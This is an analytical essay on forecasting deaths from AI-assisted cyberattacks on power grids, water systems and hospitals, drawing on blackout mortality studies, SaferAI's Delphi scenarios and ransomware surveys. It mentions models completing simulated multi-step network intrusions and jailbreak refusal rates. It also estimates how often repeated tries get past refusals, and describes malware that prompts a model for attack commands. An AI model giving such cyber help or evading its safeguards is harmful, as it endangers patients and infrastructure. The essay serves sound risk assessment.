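Even if the straight line held, the true range would be wider. Anderson and Bell's confidence intervals imply that the 90 deaths could be anything from about 45 to 135, which widens the result to between 2,000 and 12,000. New York's experience also fits the upper half of the range better than the lower, because nobody in the city was without power for much longer than 28 hours. The blackout therefore amounted to 9 or 10 million person-days at most, and the rate was about 10 deaths per million person-days or higher.

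The Iberian blackout provides a partial test. About 55 million people lost power for ten hours, or 23 million person-days, and Spain and Portugal together had 173 excess deaths in the first three days. That is 7.5 deaths per million person-days, which is within the range from New York and would mean about 5,300 deaths in the week-long example. The agreement is encouraging but could easily be luck, because the uncertainty around the 173 deaths allows any rate from about 1 to 14 per million person-days, and the best estimate over the full week drops to about 2.

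### Where the straight line breaks

Both tests involve outages of about a day or less. A week-long outage is different, probably mostly because of temperature. *How blackouts during heat waves amplify mortality and morbidity risk* simulated a blackout of several days during a heat wave in three large American cities and found that the blackout more than doubled the estimated rate of heat-related deaths in each. The share of residents who would need medical attention ranged from 3% in Atlanta to more than 50% in Phoenix. A single national rate per person-day doesn't reflect such large differences, or the fact that an attacker seeking the most harm could choose the season.

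Other evidence on heat is mixed. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite an 11% rise in deaths in the three days after a typhoon cut power in the Tokyo area in 2019. But the Tokyo study itself, *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, concluded that the outage had little effect on mortality.

The danger also changes as an outage goes on. The *Strategic National Risk Assessment* assumes that an outage of three hours or more at night causes no deaths, because critical facilities have backup power for several hours. After that, hospitals need fuel deliveries, and filling stations need electricity to pump the fuel. Batteries in home medical equipment run out sooner. A straight-line estimate adds the same number of deaths for the seventh day as for the first, although the seventh is probably more dangerous.

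There are reasons to think otherwise. The frailest people may die early, leaving fewer at extreme risk. The assessment also notes that Americans cope fairly well with outages of a few days, partly because they can move to friends, relatives or shelters with power. But if 100 million people lost electricity, many would have no such place nearby. Similarly, an ambulance can drive past a hospital disabled by ransomware to one that works normally, but in a regional blackout the second hospital would be running on its generator too.

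The best evidence on deaths after the first few days comes from Florida. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* compared nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma with homes that did not. Because all the homes had been through the hurricane, the comparison partly separates the effect of the outage from that of the storm. Deaths were about 25% higher within seven days in the homes that lost power, and about 10% higher within 30 days.

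Extra deaths seem to have kept accumulating after the first week, despite the fall from 25% to 10%. A 25% rise for a week, followed by a return to normal, would average about 6% over 30 days, and less if the outage had only brought deaths forward. The intervals are wide enough to leave some doubt, but this pattern resembles New York in 2003 more than Spain in 2025.

Hurricane Maria in 2017 gives a rough idea of the deaths from a much longer disruption. Harvard researchers surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households in Puerto Rico and estimated nearly 5,000 excess deaths in the months after the storm, according to Scientific American's *Hurricane Maria Contributed to Nearly 5,000 Deaths, Researchers Say*. If all 3.3 million residents had been without power for 100 days, that would be about 15 deaths per million person-days. Many got power back sooner, so the rate per day without power was higher.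 But the estimate includes every effect of the hurricane, so it can't show how much power loss alone contributed. It is also extrapolated from a small sample, since a survey that size would find only a few dozen deaths. The estimate doesn't support the idea that the danger falls as an outage continues.

### GovAI's $100 billion scenario

The example of 100 million people without power for a week comes from GovAI's scenario of a grid cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage. This is four orders of magnitude more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record. It amounts to 700 million person-days without power, about 14,000 times the roughly 50,000 person-days in the 2015 attack in Ukraine.

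GovAI considers two ways such an attack could succeed. The attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could trigger a blackout that cascades through the grid and then sustain it. The main constraint seems to be operational capacity, because attackers would have to coordinate many different capabilities against dozens to hundreds of targets. GovAI found no single narrow technical obstacle on either route that an AI model might remove.

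This makes the scenario hard to test for. A developer can check whether a model finds flaws in a given program, but it is much harder to check whether the model would let a group manage a hundred intrusions at once, and any one technical test would provide little evidence of that. The finding also means that improvements in AI agents' ability to plan and work together may matter as much here as improvements in their hacking skills.

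GovAI concludes that developers should not use the $100 billion scenario to trigger costly safeguards designed specifically for it. It reasons that a model that enabled low-skilled attackers to cause this much damage would probably pose more serious risks than grid attacks. It also reasons that the most capable states may already be able to mount such an attack, and that fear of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them outside active conflict, so making the attack easier would have an unclear effect. The argument about deterrence is weaker in wartime, when a state would have most reason to attack.

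GovAI suggests that attacks causing $10 billion in damage may make more useful capability thresholds, because they appear qualitatively easier. The mortality evidence also supports this. At the same cost per person-day, $10 billion corresponds to about 70 million person-days and roughly 400 to 800 deaths. That is close to the size of the 2003 blackout, so assessors could compare it with a real event. Estimating deaths from a $100 billion attack requires extrapolating from one day to seven, and from one city to almost a third of the country.

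Even $10 billion is a high threshold when measured in deaths. A blackout would pass the 50-death minimum in SB 53 at roughly 4 to 9 million person-days without power, about what New York City went through in 2003. Based on GovAI's ratio of damage to disruption, a blackout of that size would cost around $0.6 to $1.3 billion. A developer that prepared only for $10 billion attacks could overlook one that killed several hundred people.

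### Lloyd's scenario and Johansmeyer's objection

A decade earlier, *Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, described a similar scenario in which a cyberattack blacks out 15 states and Washington, DC, home to 93 million people. Insurance Journal lists loss of life and disrupted water supplies among the consequences. According to Fortune (2015), Lloyd's expected deaths to rise as health and safety systems failed.

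Lloyd's describes three versions of the attack by how much electricity the region would lose over 30 days. If the share of electricity lost roughly matches the share of people without power, each loss can be converted to person-days without power, and then to deaths using the New York rate.

| Version | Electricity lost over 30 days | Person-days | Illustrative deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 13.5% | 380 million | 2,000–4,000 |
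| S2 | 28.9% | 810 million | 4,500–9,000 |
| X1 | 49.4% | 1.4 billion | 8,000–15,500 |

GovAI's scenario falls between the first two, but its estimated cost per person-day is much lower, at about $140. Lloyd's estimates range from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion, or around $650 to $700 per person-day.

Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, argues that the Lloyd's figures are out of line with history. The 2003 blackout affected about 50 million people and cost less than $10 billion, while the Lloyd's figures have roughly twice as many people affected and more than 24 times the cost. This comparison leaves out duration. The 2003 blackout cost up to $200 per person per day, and on that measure the Lloyd's cost is closer to three times as high. Some of that gap could be real, because businesses run out of stock and backup fuel as an outage continues. Johansmeyer is probably right that the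 Lloyd's estimate is too high, but by much less than his comparison suggests.

Lloyd's says its scenario is a hypothetical stress test and doesn't predict any catastrophe. But Fortune reports a "benchmark return period" of one in 200, which a reader could mistake for a measured probability. The historical data in the methods appendix would not support such a probability. They include a July 2012 thunderstorm that supposedly knocked out 330,000 megawatts in one grid region, when peak demand in that region and its neighbour combined was 194,000 megawatts. Errors like this feed into the curves that show how often outages of a given size occur.

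Johansmeyer objects more broadly that damage from cyberattacks is often reversible, so their effects tend not to last. He found only eight cases of sabotage or data destruction against energy infrastructure among 873 state-linked operations recorded between 2005 and 2023. He also argues that a blackout would be unlikely to cause civil unrest. New York's 1977 blackout caused unrest that may have accounted for up to 80% of the economic damage, but the similar blackout of 1965 caused none.

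The record is good evidence that large attacks are rare. The ability to repair the damage is less reassuring, because repairs don't undo deaths, as the Synnovis attack showed, and the time they take depends on what was damaged. Operators can restart a grid if its equipment is intact. But large transformers have to be custom-built, and the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* describes America's capacity to replace them rapidly as unproven.

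### The thin evidence on water

No equivalent of the New York study provides a death rate for water failures, partly because water usually fails along with something else. The 2003 blackout stopped the pumps that supply drinking water in buildings of more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. After Superstorm Sandy in 2012, many New Yorkers went without power, water and heat together for an extended period. The 90 deaths from the 2003 blackout already include any caused by lack of water, and nobody can separate them out. Adding a separate figure for water to an estimate based on New York would therefore risk counting some deaths twice.

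A long blackout could still do more harm by cutting off water than the New York rate reflects. The NYC Health Department found that 58% of residents had a working flashlight and a three-day supply of food and water. Those stores would last through a one-day failure but not a week-long one. Dialysis clinics and fire services would be in trouble much sooner, since both need large volumes of water.

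An attack on a water system can also cause second-order harm, as when the taps run dry and a dialysis patient misses treatment, or direct harm, as when the attack poisons the water and people drink it. Person-days without water are a reasonable starting point for estimating the second-order harm. To estimate the direct harm, an assessor would need to know how many people drank the water before anyone warned them, and how toxic it was.

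Recent attacks have not filled the gap. The Washington Free Beacon's *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* refers to news in 2026 that Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for several days while water plants in 12 American states faced significant cyberattacks. It is an opinion column, which is weak evidence for either event. It calls the power plant relatively minor and doesn't report how many people, if any, lost power or water. A grid can often replace one small plant's output with power from others, so even a shutdown of several days might add no person-days without power.

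## Forecasting the deaths that AI assistance would add

The death rates for hospital attacks and blackouts apply once an attack has succeeded. To forecast how many deaths an AI model would add, an analyst also has to estimate how many more attacks there would be and how many more would succeed. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues, a team led by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, tried to do this for financial harm. They built nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur who redirects company invoices to a leading state that steals missile designs. The others cover data theft, the sale of stolen logins, floods of traffic that knock websites offline, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity companies.

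### From a benchmark score to expected damage

Every scenario uses the same formula:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

In the scenario the paper sets out in full, criminal groups of about ten people steal data from companies with 75 to 250 employees and lock their systems. The team estimates that without useful AI there are 10 such groups, each makes 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success does about $0.8 million of damage. That comes to $102 million a year.

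Most of these inputs are estimates. Criminal groups don't publish their numbers, so the team started with roughly 700 crews that rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that 200 of them had about ten members, that 40% of these crews attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and locked data, and that 29% of those broke in through a software flaw. That leaves nine or ten groups, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

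The 6.4% chance of success is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, because failure at any step ends the attack. An attacker has a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of running malicious code, a 70% chance of gaining administrator rights, and so on. Small improvements compound, so if AI raised each probability by a tenth (from 60% to 66%, for example), the overall chance of success would rise from 6.4% to about 15%.

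Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, to connect these inputs to what an AI model can do. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that reward people for finding them. The team ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty, then asked experts what value each factor would have if every attacker had an AI that could complete a given task and all the easier ones. An analyst can look up any new model's score in the resulting table to find the experts' estimates.

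The baseline is a world in which AI can't complete even the easiest of these tasks. The table below compares it with AI that matches the best scores of late 2025 and with AI that can complete the hardest tasks the team selected. The figures are the most likely values for the small-company scenario, and those in the last two columns come from simulated experts.

| Factor | No useful AI | Late-2025 AI | Hardest tasks completed |
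|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group a year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

The benchmarks are often poorly matched to the factors they are used to predict. The team used Cybench to predict the size of ransoms because some of its puzzles involve cryptography, but they acknowledge that ransoms probably have little to do with either benchmark. Deaths per attack would be even harder to predict this way, because no hacking puzzle measures whether an attacker could identify a hospital whose patients can't go elsewhere.

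### Nine human experts and five simulated ones

The estimates came from a Delphi study. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, the experts separately gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. The experts then met online to discuss their differences and revised their answers.

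Some arguments concerned matters that no benchmark covers. Several panellists thought AI would add few new criminal groups because the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation is not technical. LockBit, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other panellists replied that newcomers could reuse old ransomware code without joining an operation.

The human panel covered only the small-company scenario, because that scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For all nine scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, play five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

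The team combined the estimates using Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times (100,000 for the simulated experts), and the results form a distribution of possible damage.

Drawing all the factors from the same expert preserves any correlation between them. Suppose one expert expects 10 attempts with a 5% success rate and another expects 20 attempts with a 15% success rate. Averaging each factor first gives 15 attempts at 10%, or 1.5 successes. But the experts' own forecasts are 0.5 and 3 successes, which average 1.75. This average is higher because the expert who expects more attempts also expects a higher success rate.

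AI at its late-2025 level increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing. Expected damage fell in the espionage scenario and in ransomware against large companies, which would be surprising if it were real. The reason given in the simulated experts' responses was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But the team also noticed that the ranges in these responses were narrower than the baseline's, which removed some very high values and lowered the average, so at least part of the fall is an artefact of the method.

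The seven-of-nine result comes entirely from simulated experts, and the one scenario that human experts also estimated gives reason for caution. The two groups' probability estimates were close, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the cost of an attack, were as much as 70% lower. Because these gaps multiply, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times as large, and nobody knows which group is closer to the truth.

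Uncertainty also grows with the AI's ability. For the small-company scenario, the simulated experts' 5th and 95th percentiles were about $9 million and $1.7 billion a year with late-2025 AI, and $30 million and $2.9 billion with an AI that completes the hardest tasks. The range widens by two-thirds in dollars, although the ratio between its ends falls from about 200 to 100. The human experts gave extreme outcomes more weight at each higher level of ability, which makes sense because they were guessing about systems that nobody had yet seen. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

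### Dividing the increase among the factors

A developer who wants to reduce the added harm needs to know where it comes from. This is hard to work out when several factors are multiplied together, because the effect of changing one depends on how much the others have changed.

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year and 10% succeed, for 10 successes. AI raises the attempts to 150 and the success rate to 20%, for 30 successes. If the attempts change first, they add 5 successes (from 10 to 15), and the success rate adds the other 15. If the success rate changes first, each adds 10. A factor's Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is its average contribution over every possible order. Here that is (5 + 10) / 2 = 7.5 successes for the attempts and (15 + 10) / 2 = 12.5 for the success rate, or 37.5% and 62.5% of the 20 added successes.

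Murray and colleagues apply the method to the logarithm of the damage. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the order stops mattering and each factor's contribution is simply

log(value with AI / value without AI)

In the example, the attempts contribute log(1.5) and the success rate log(2), which are 37% and 63% of the total. The answer is nearly the same as before and much quicker to calculate. A factor that AI makes smaller has a negative contribution. The team then reports each factor as a share of the total movement, counting increases and decreases alike, so the shares can't be read as portions of the net increase.

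Across the nine scenarios, the factor that mattered most in one could be insignificant in another, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. A developer who targets only one factor, for example with a filter that blocks help with writing malware, may therefore leave much of the increase in place.

### Replacing dollars with deaths

None of these results is a forecast of deaths, because the study measures all harm in dollars for simplicity. When the human panel discussed ransoms, someone raised the possibility of "nastier" ransomware that targets healthcare and threatens to harm patients. The study's calculation has no term for harm to patients, so that possibility could affect the results only by making the ransom larger.

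The sabotage scenarios show how much this leaves out. In the larger one, attackers switch off about 30 substations, cutting power to roughly a million customers. If each customer is a household of 2.7 people and the outage lasts a day, the New York rate of 6 to 11 deaths per million person-days implies 16 to 30 deaths. An analyst could add that estimate to the scenario without changing anything else.

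For hospitals, the analyst replaces damage per successful attack with deaths per successful attack. The numbers below are invented, but two of them are close to real figures. The baseline of 15 successful attacks a year is near the 12 or so a year that American hospitals suffered between 2016 and 2021, and one death per attack roughly matches the Medicare estimate.

- Without AI: 10 groups × 30 attempts × 5% × 1 death = 15 deaths a year.
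- With AI: 12 groups × 40 attempts × 7.5% × 1.2 deaths = 43 deaths a year.

The AI therefore adds 28 deaths a year. Deaths per successful attack could rise if attackers find and destroy more backups, which prolongs the outage, or if they choose hospitals farther from any other.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Deaths a year if only this factor changed | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
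| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 | 17% |
| Attempts per group | 30 | 40 | 20 | 27% |
| Probability of success | 5% | 7.5% | 22.5 | 38% |
| Deaths per success | 1 | 1.2 | 18 | 17% |

The four factors add a total of 18.5 deaths when changed one at a time. Changing all four together adds about ten more because their effects multiply. An analyst who added up the separate results would therefore miss about a third of the increase.

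Which input the analyst most needs to get right also depends on how uncertain each one is, and the shares do not show that. The next table varies one input at a time across a plausible range and holds the others at their central values. The range for deaths per success follows from the confidence interval in the American hospital study, and the other ranges are invented.

| Input | Range | Deaths AI adds in a year |
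|---|---|---|
| Groups with AI | 10 to 20 | 21 to 57 |
| Attempts per group with AI | 30 to 60 | 17 to 50 |
| Probability of success with AI | 5% to 15% | 14 to 71 |
| Deaths per success without AI (20% higher with it) | 0.3 to 1.7 | 8 to 48 |

Better evidence on the probability of success would narrow the forecast most, because that input has the widest effect. But deaths per success could lower the forecast furthest, and estimating it better will take more studies of hospital patients, since testing AI models wouldn't help.

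Counting deaths also changes which attacks count as successful. In the small-company scenario, an attack succeeds only if the criminals both steal the data and lock the systems. A hospital's patients are in danger as soon as the systems lock, even if the theft fails. Leaving out the two steps that concern stolen data raises the baseline chance of success from 6.4% to about 8.4%, assuming the other steps stay the same. An AI that only made it easier to steal and sell records would add a lot of financial damage and perhaps no deaths. An analyst who multiplied SaferAI's dollar results by some number of deaths per million dollars would misestimate the deaths in both cases.

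### Thresholds stated as probabilities

A forecast like this is useful to a developer only if it can trigger a decision. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed AI companies' published cyber thresholds in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* and found that most were yes-or-no tests of ability. Many depend on words such as "meaningful" or "significant", which a company can interpret as it likes. A few contain numbers. The AI company Magic uses a tenfold fall in the cost of finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure, and an early draft of OpenAI's framework used a saving of more than half of attackers' time. Of the paper's examples, only xAI's counts deaths, with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

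They also object to measuring a new model only against the AI that already exists, because small increases can then add up unnoticed. Suppose ten models are released one after another and each raises hospital deaths by 5%. If there were 15 deaths a year at the start, there would be 24 after the tenth release, though no single release would have added more than about 1.2. A developer deciding on one release still needs to compare the new model with existing AI, but somebody should also track the total increase over the no-AI baseline.

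Jackson and colleagues propose that developers build Bayesian networks from many kinds of evidence, update them as evidence arrives, and set thresholds on the resulting probabilities. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point represents an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the probability of another. SaferAI's calculation already has this form, with the benchmark score at the top.

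A small invented example shows how this could work for deaths. Before testing a model, a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that it could break into a typical hospital network unaided. If it could, the developer puts the chance that its release would add more than 20 deaths a year at 40%. If not, the chance is 5%. The overall chance is

0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 15.5%

The model then passes a hacking test that 90% of capable models would pass, along with 20% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is capable rises to

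(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 66%

and the chance of more than 20 added deaths rises to about 28%. A developer that had promised to add safeguards above 25% would now have to add them. Had the model failed the test, the figure would have dropped to about 7%.

This is clearer than asking whether the uplift is "meaningful", and an outsider can check each step. But the decision depends heavily on the 40%, which is a judgement about criminals and hospitals that no test of the model can supply. If it were 20%, the result would be about 15%, well under the threshold, even if the model passed the same test. Jackson and colleagues illustrate their approach with phishing, where data on attacks are fairly plentiful, but data on deaths are much scarcer.

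### One definition of catastrophe for deaths and money

Forecasters can ask experts about the outcome directly instead of estimating each factor. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. Those who assessed weapons and cyberattacks gave, on average, a 21% chance that AI would contribute to a catastrophe of this kind by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. Their average estimate was 12% if practical, cost-effective precautions were taken.

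These numbers are hard to turn into a forecast of deaths. The category covers biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as well as hacking, and "catastrophic" meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an equally grave loss that is hard to count, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts may therefore have had different events in mind, such as a pandemic or a very expensive outage.

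GovAI estimates that a week-long blackout affecting 100 million people would cost about $100 billion, and at the New York rate it might kill 4,000 to 8,000 people. A cyberattack that caused such a blackout would roughly reach the cost limit for a catastrophe, but with less than 1% of the deaths that the other limit requires. Treating the two limits as equivalent would value a life at $100,000, which the researchers surely didn't intend. They acknowledge that the points on their scale may not be equivalent, and that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify.

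The study is better evidence that experts consider the risk serious than it is of how many people might die. An analyst who wanted an estimate of deaths would have to ask experts for one separately, with different questions for hacking and biological weapons.

### How quickly the forecasts date

SaferAI based its late-2025 level of AI ability on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted, and on an OpenAI system that found 12.5% of the flaws in BountyBench. Both systems are now far behind newer models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra, a newer OpenAI model, solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

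Benchmarks also become less useful over time. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. A perfect score on the old version can't distinguish this model from a better one. SaferAI's table has a similar limit because it stops at the hardest tasks the team selected. For a model that can do harder tasks, an analyst could start from the last column but would need new tasks and new expert estimates to go further.

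Some newer tests measure whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, builds simulated networks for these tests. Earlier in 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 6 of 10 attempts and broke into a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

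After preliminary tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold in its framework. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. Like most of the thresholds that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, it describes an ability without stating the harm that would result.

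The institute's simulated networks have no active defenders, so nobody investigates alarms, disconnects machines or resets stolen passwords. The tests show that the models can carry out the technical steps, but not how often they would succeed against a hospital whose staff respond. If a security team stopped half of such intrusions, a success rate of 60% in the test would become 30% in practice. The drop would be smaller at a hospital with nobody on duty overnight, where an attacker might have hours before anyone reacted. Tests with defenders of varying skill would help an analyst estimate the probability of success much better, and that probability is the factor with the widest effect in the hospital example.

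The amount of work an attempt takes may matter as much as the success rate. Murray and colleagues estimated that a ten-person group could in practice make at most about 150 attempts a year, partly because they expected an average attempt to take four or five days of one person's work. If an AI can do most of that work cheaply, staff time no longer limits the number of attacks. The simulated experts gave other reasons for restraint, including the risk of attracting the police, and those still apply. Even so, their view that AI would do relatively little to increase attempts seems less reliable now that a model can complete a 32-step attack in a test.

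Attackers also have to get the model to help them. Murray and colleagues assumed unrestricted access, but suggest that future work could multiply the result by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick it into giving cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A determined attacker can try again, so the remaining 8.5% shouldn't be used as that probability. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would give a 59% chance that at least one did. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can ban a suspicious user after the first few, so the right multiplier could be higher or lower than either 8.5% or 59%.

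These tests provide evidence about attempts, success and access, but not about how many patients die when a hospital's systems fail, so an updated forecast would still take that number from the hospital studies. In the invented example, doubling the attempts with AI to 80 per group and the success rate to 15% would raise the added deaths from 28 a year to about 158. No test so far has established the number of attempts or the success rate for real hospitals.

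## Finding out how much AI contributed to attacks that happened

Forecasts of AI-assisted attacks depend on facts about real attackers, such as how many use AI and how much more often they succeed with it. Surveys of victims, AI developers' reports on misuse and investigations of single attacks all provide some evidence. To use it, an assessor has to separate three claims:

- The attackers used AI, even if a model only polished an email.
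- The attackers needed AI, so without it the attack would have failed or never begun.
- The attackers needed one particular model, so no other would have been enough.

A developer deciding whether to restrict its model needs to know whether attackers could carry out their attacks without it. Most published figures show only how often people believe attackers used AI.

### How victims could know

In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reported that criminals had used AI in attacks on 84% of surveyed victims. The figure comes from the *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) by Semperis, which sells identity security and recovery products. Semperis commissioned a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries. All of them worked for organisations where ransomware had disrupted business, according to THE Journal's *Ransomware Attacks Move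 Beyond Enterprise Systems to Theaten Employees' Families* (2026).

The 84% combines the 40% of survey respondents who reported an AI-based attack with the 44% who said attackers had exploited their organisation's own AI agents or systems. A criminal who tricks a company's AI assistant into revealing a password doesn't need any AI of their own, so 40% is the better figure for attackers' use of AI. But it may be too low. Some attackers probably used AI to exploit a victim's AI, and Semperis seems to have put each respondent in only one group, since the two percentages add up to exactly 84%.

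The 84% is a share of respondents, although Semperis also describes it as a share of attacks. The two shares can differ because 69% of respondents had been targets more than once in the past year. If 100 organisations each suffered three attacks, and the attackers used AI in one attack on each, all 100 could report an AI-based attack even though only a third of the attacks involved AI.

Victims also see only their own side of an attack. They have the email that fooled an employee, the malicious program and some record of what the intruder did on the network. A chatbot or a careful person could have written a fluent email, and an AI agent or an ordinary script could have run hundreds of commands in a minute. Semperis's summary of the survey doesn't explain how respondents told the difference.

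Investigators sometimes find better evidence. *3AM Hits European Schools*, by Baciu, describes a ransomware attack that the security company Bitdefender investigated. A person carried out some parts of the attack by hand, and an "agentic loop" carried out others. In such a loop, a model acts, reads the result and chooses its next step. Bitdefender published this in November 2026 and called it the first case of its kind that its team had investigated. If such cases are that new to the team, it is hard to see how 40% of victims could have suffered AI-based attacks, unless most respondents meant something more modest, such as an AI-written email.

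The evidence is also strong when malware contains its own instructions to a model. Google reported in November 2025 that Russian military hackers had used such a program in Ukraine. The program prompted Qwen, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), to generate commands for it during the attack.

But proof that a program uses AI doesn't establish who made it. In 2025 the security company ESET announced the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program did use AI, but ESET was wrong to think that criminals were already using it. It was a prototype from researchers at New York University, according to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*.

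Proofpoint (2026), another security company, asked victims about AI's effect as well as its use. It surveyed 953 cybersecurity professionals in 12 countries, and 65% of the organisations affected by ransomware said AI made the attack more effective. This is closer to a claim about cause, but the respondents couldn't compare the attack with the same one carried out without AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026), 40% said the attack got past their controls because the first message looked so genuine that the employee suspected nothing, but employees also fell for convincing messages before chatbots existed. Proofpoint's chief strategy officer, Ryan Kalember, said that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" but has improved the attacks that lead to it.

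Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) gives some support to Kalember's view. In its survey of 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware, malicious email was the root cause of 26% of incidents and phishing of 24%. For the first time in four years, software flaws were not the most common root cause. If AI helped only by improving these emails and phishing messages, the figures suggest it could have contributed to no more than about half of the attacks.

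### The withdrawn 80% figure

An earlier estimate was badly flawed and measured something different from the 84%, though the two figures are close. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,811 attacks from 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 of them (80.83%) to "AI-enabled" gangs. Two of the four authors worked at MIT Sloan, a business school, and two at the company Safe Security.

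The paper lists eight gangs, beginning with LockBit (815 attacks) and RansomHub (548), and their attacks add up to exactly 2,272. It evidently labels whole gangs as AI-enabled and then counts all their attacks. By this method, if one LockBit member had used a chatbot to draft one ransom note, all 815 attacks would count as AI-driven. The paper even gives WannaCry as an example of an AI-powered attack, although that program simply copied itself from one computer to the next.

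MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after security researchers ridiculed it, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the ransomware gangs, said the paper gave no evidence for its claim that nearly all the major gangs used AI, and that the claim was untrue. Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware is growing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. Asking for a better measure is reasonable, but the paper's title had already stated a measurement.

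Beaumont's criticism leaves the true share for 2023 and 2024 unknown, so nobody can use the two figures to show a rise from 80% to 84%. It doesn't establish that the share was low.

### From use to cause

Even a reliable figure for AI use would overstate AI's effect, because many of the attacks would have succeeded anyway. The attributable fraction corrects for this:

share of successful attacks due to AI = p × (R − 1) / R

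Here p is the share of successful attacks in which the attackers used AI, and R is how many times as likely an attack is to succeed with AI as without it. Suppose p is 84% and R is 1.25. Out of 100 successful attacks, 84 used AI, and about 67 of those (84 / 1.25) would have succeeded without it. The other 17 are due to AI:

0.84 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 16.8%

This calculation uses the wrong figure from the Semperis survey, since the 84% includes attackers who exploited a victim's AI. Using 40% instead gives 8%.

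R matters more than the choice between the two percentages, but no survey has measured it, so the 1.25 is an assumption. For comparison, SaferAI's simulated experts expected late-2025 AI to help attackers get in and gain administrator rights, and multiplying those two gains gives an R of about 1.2.

| R | Due to AI if 40% of successful attacks used it | Due to AI if 84% used it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4% | 8% |
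| 1.25 | 8% | 17% |
| 2 | 20% | 42% |
| 5 | 32% | 67% |

R also has to include any extra attacks AI makes possible. If AI lets gangs make 1.5 times as many attempts, and each attempt is 1.25 times as likely to succeed, R is 1.5 × 1.25 = 1.875. With AI used in 40% of attacks, the share due to AI is then 19%. Counting only the higher success rate would give 8%.

Comparing gangs that use AI with gangs that don't could give a misleading R, because the two groups may differ in skill. R will look too high if the most skilled gangs adopt AI first, since their skill explains part of their success, and too low if novices adopt it first because they need more help.

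To apply the fraction to deaths, an assessor needs the share of deaths, not attacks, that involved AI. The following rough illustration assumes the two shares are equal. The FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks on American healthcare in 2025, according to Think Global Health. If a fifth of them hit hospitals, as in the database for 2016–2021, and each of those led to the death of about one Medicare patient, about 92 Medicare patients would have died. If the fraction is 8%, about seven of those deaths would be due to AI, and if it is 17%, about 15 would be. Nobody has checked whether these assumptions hold.

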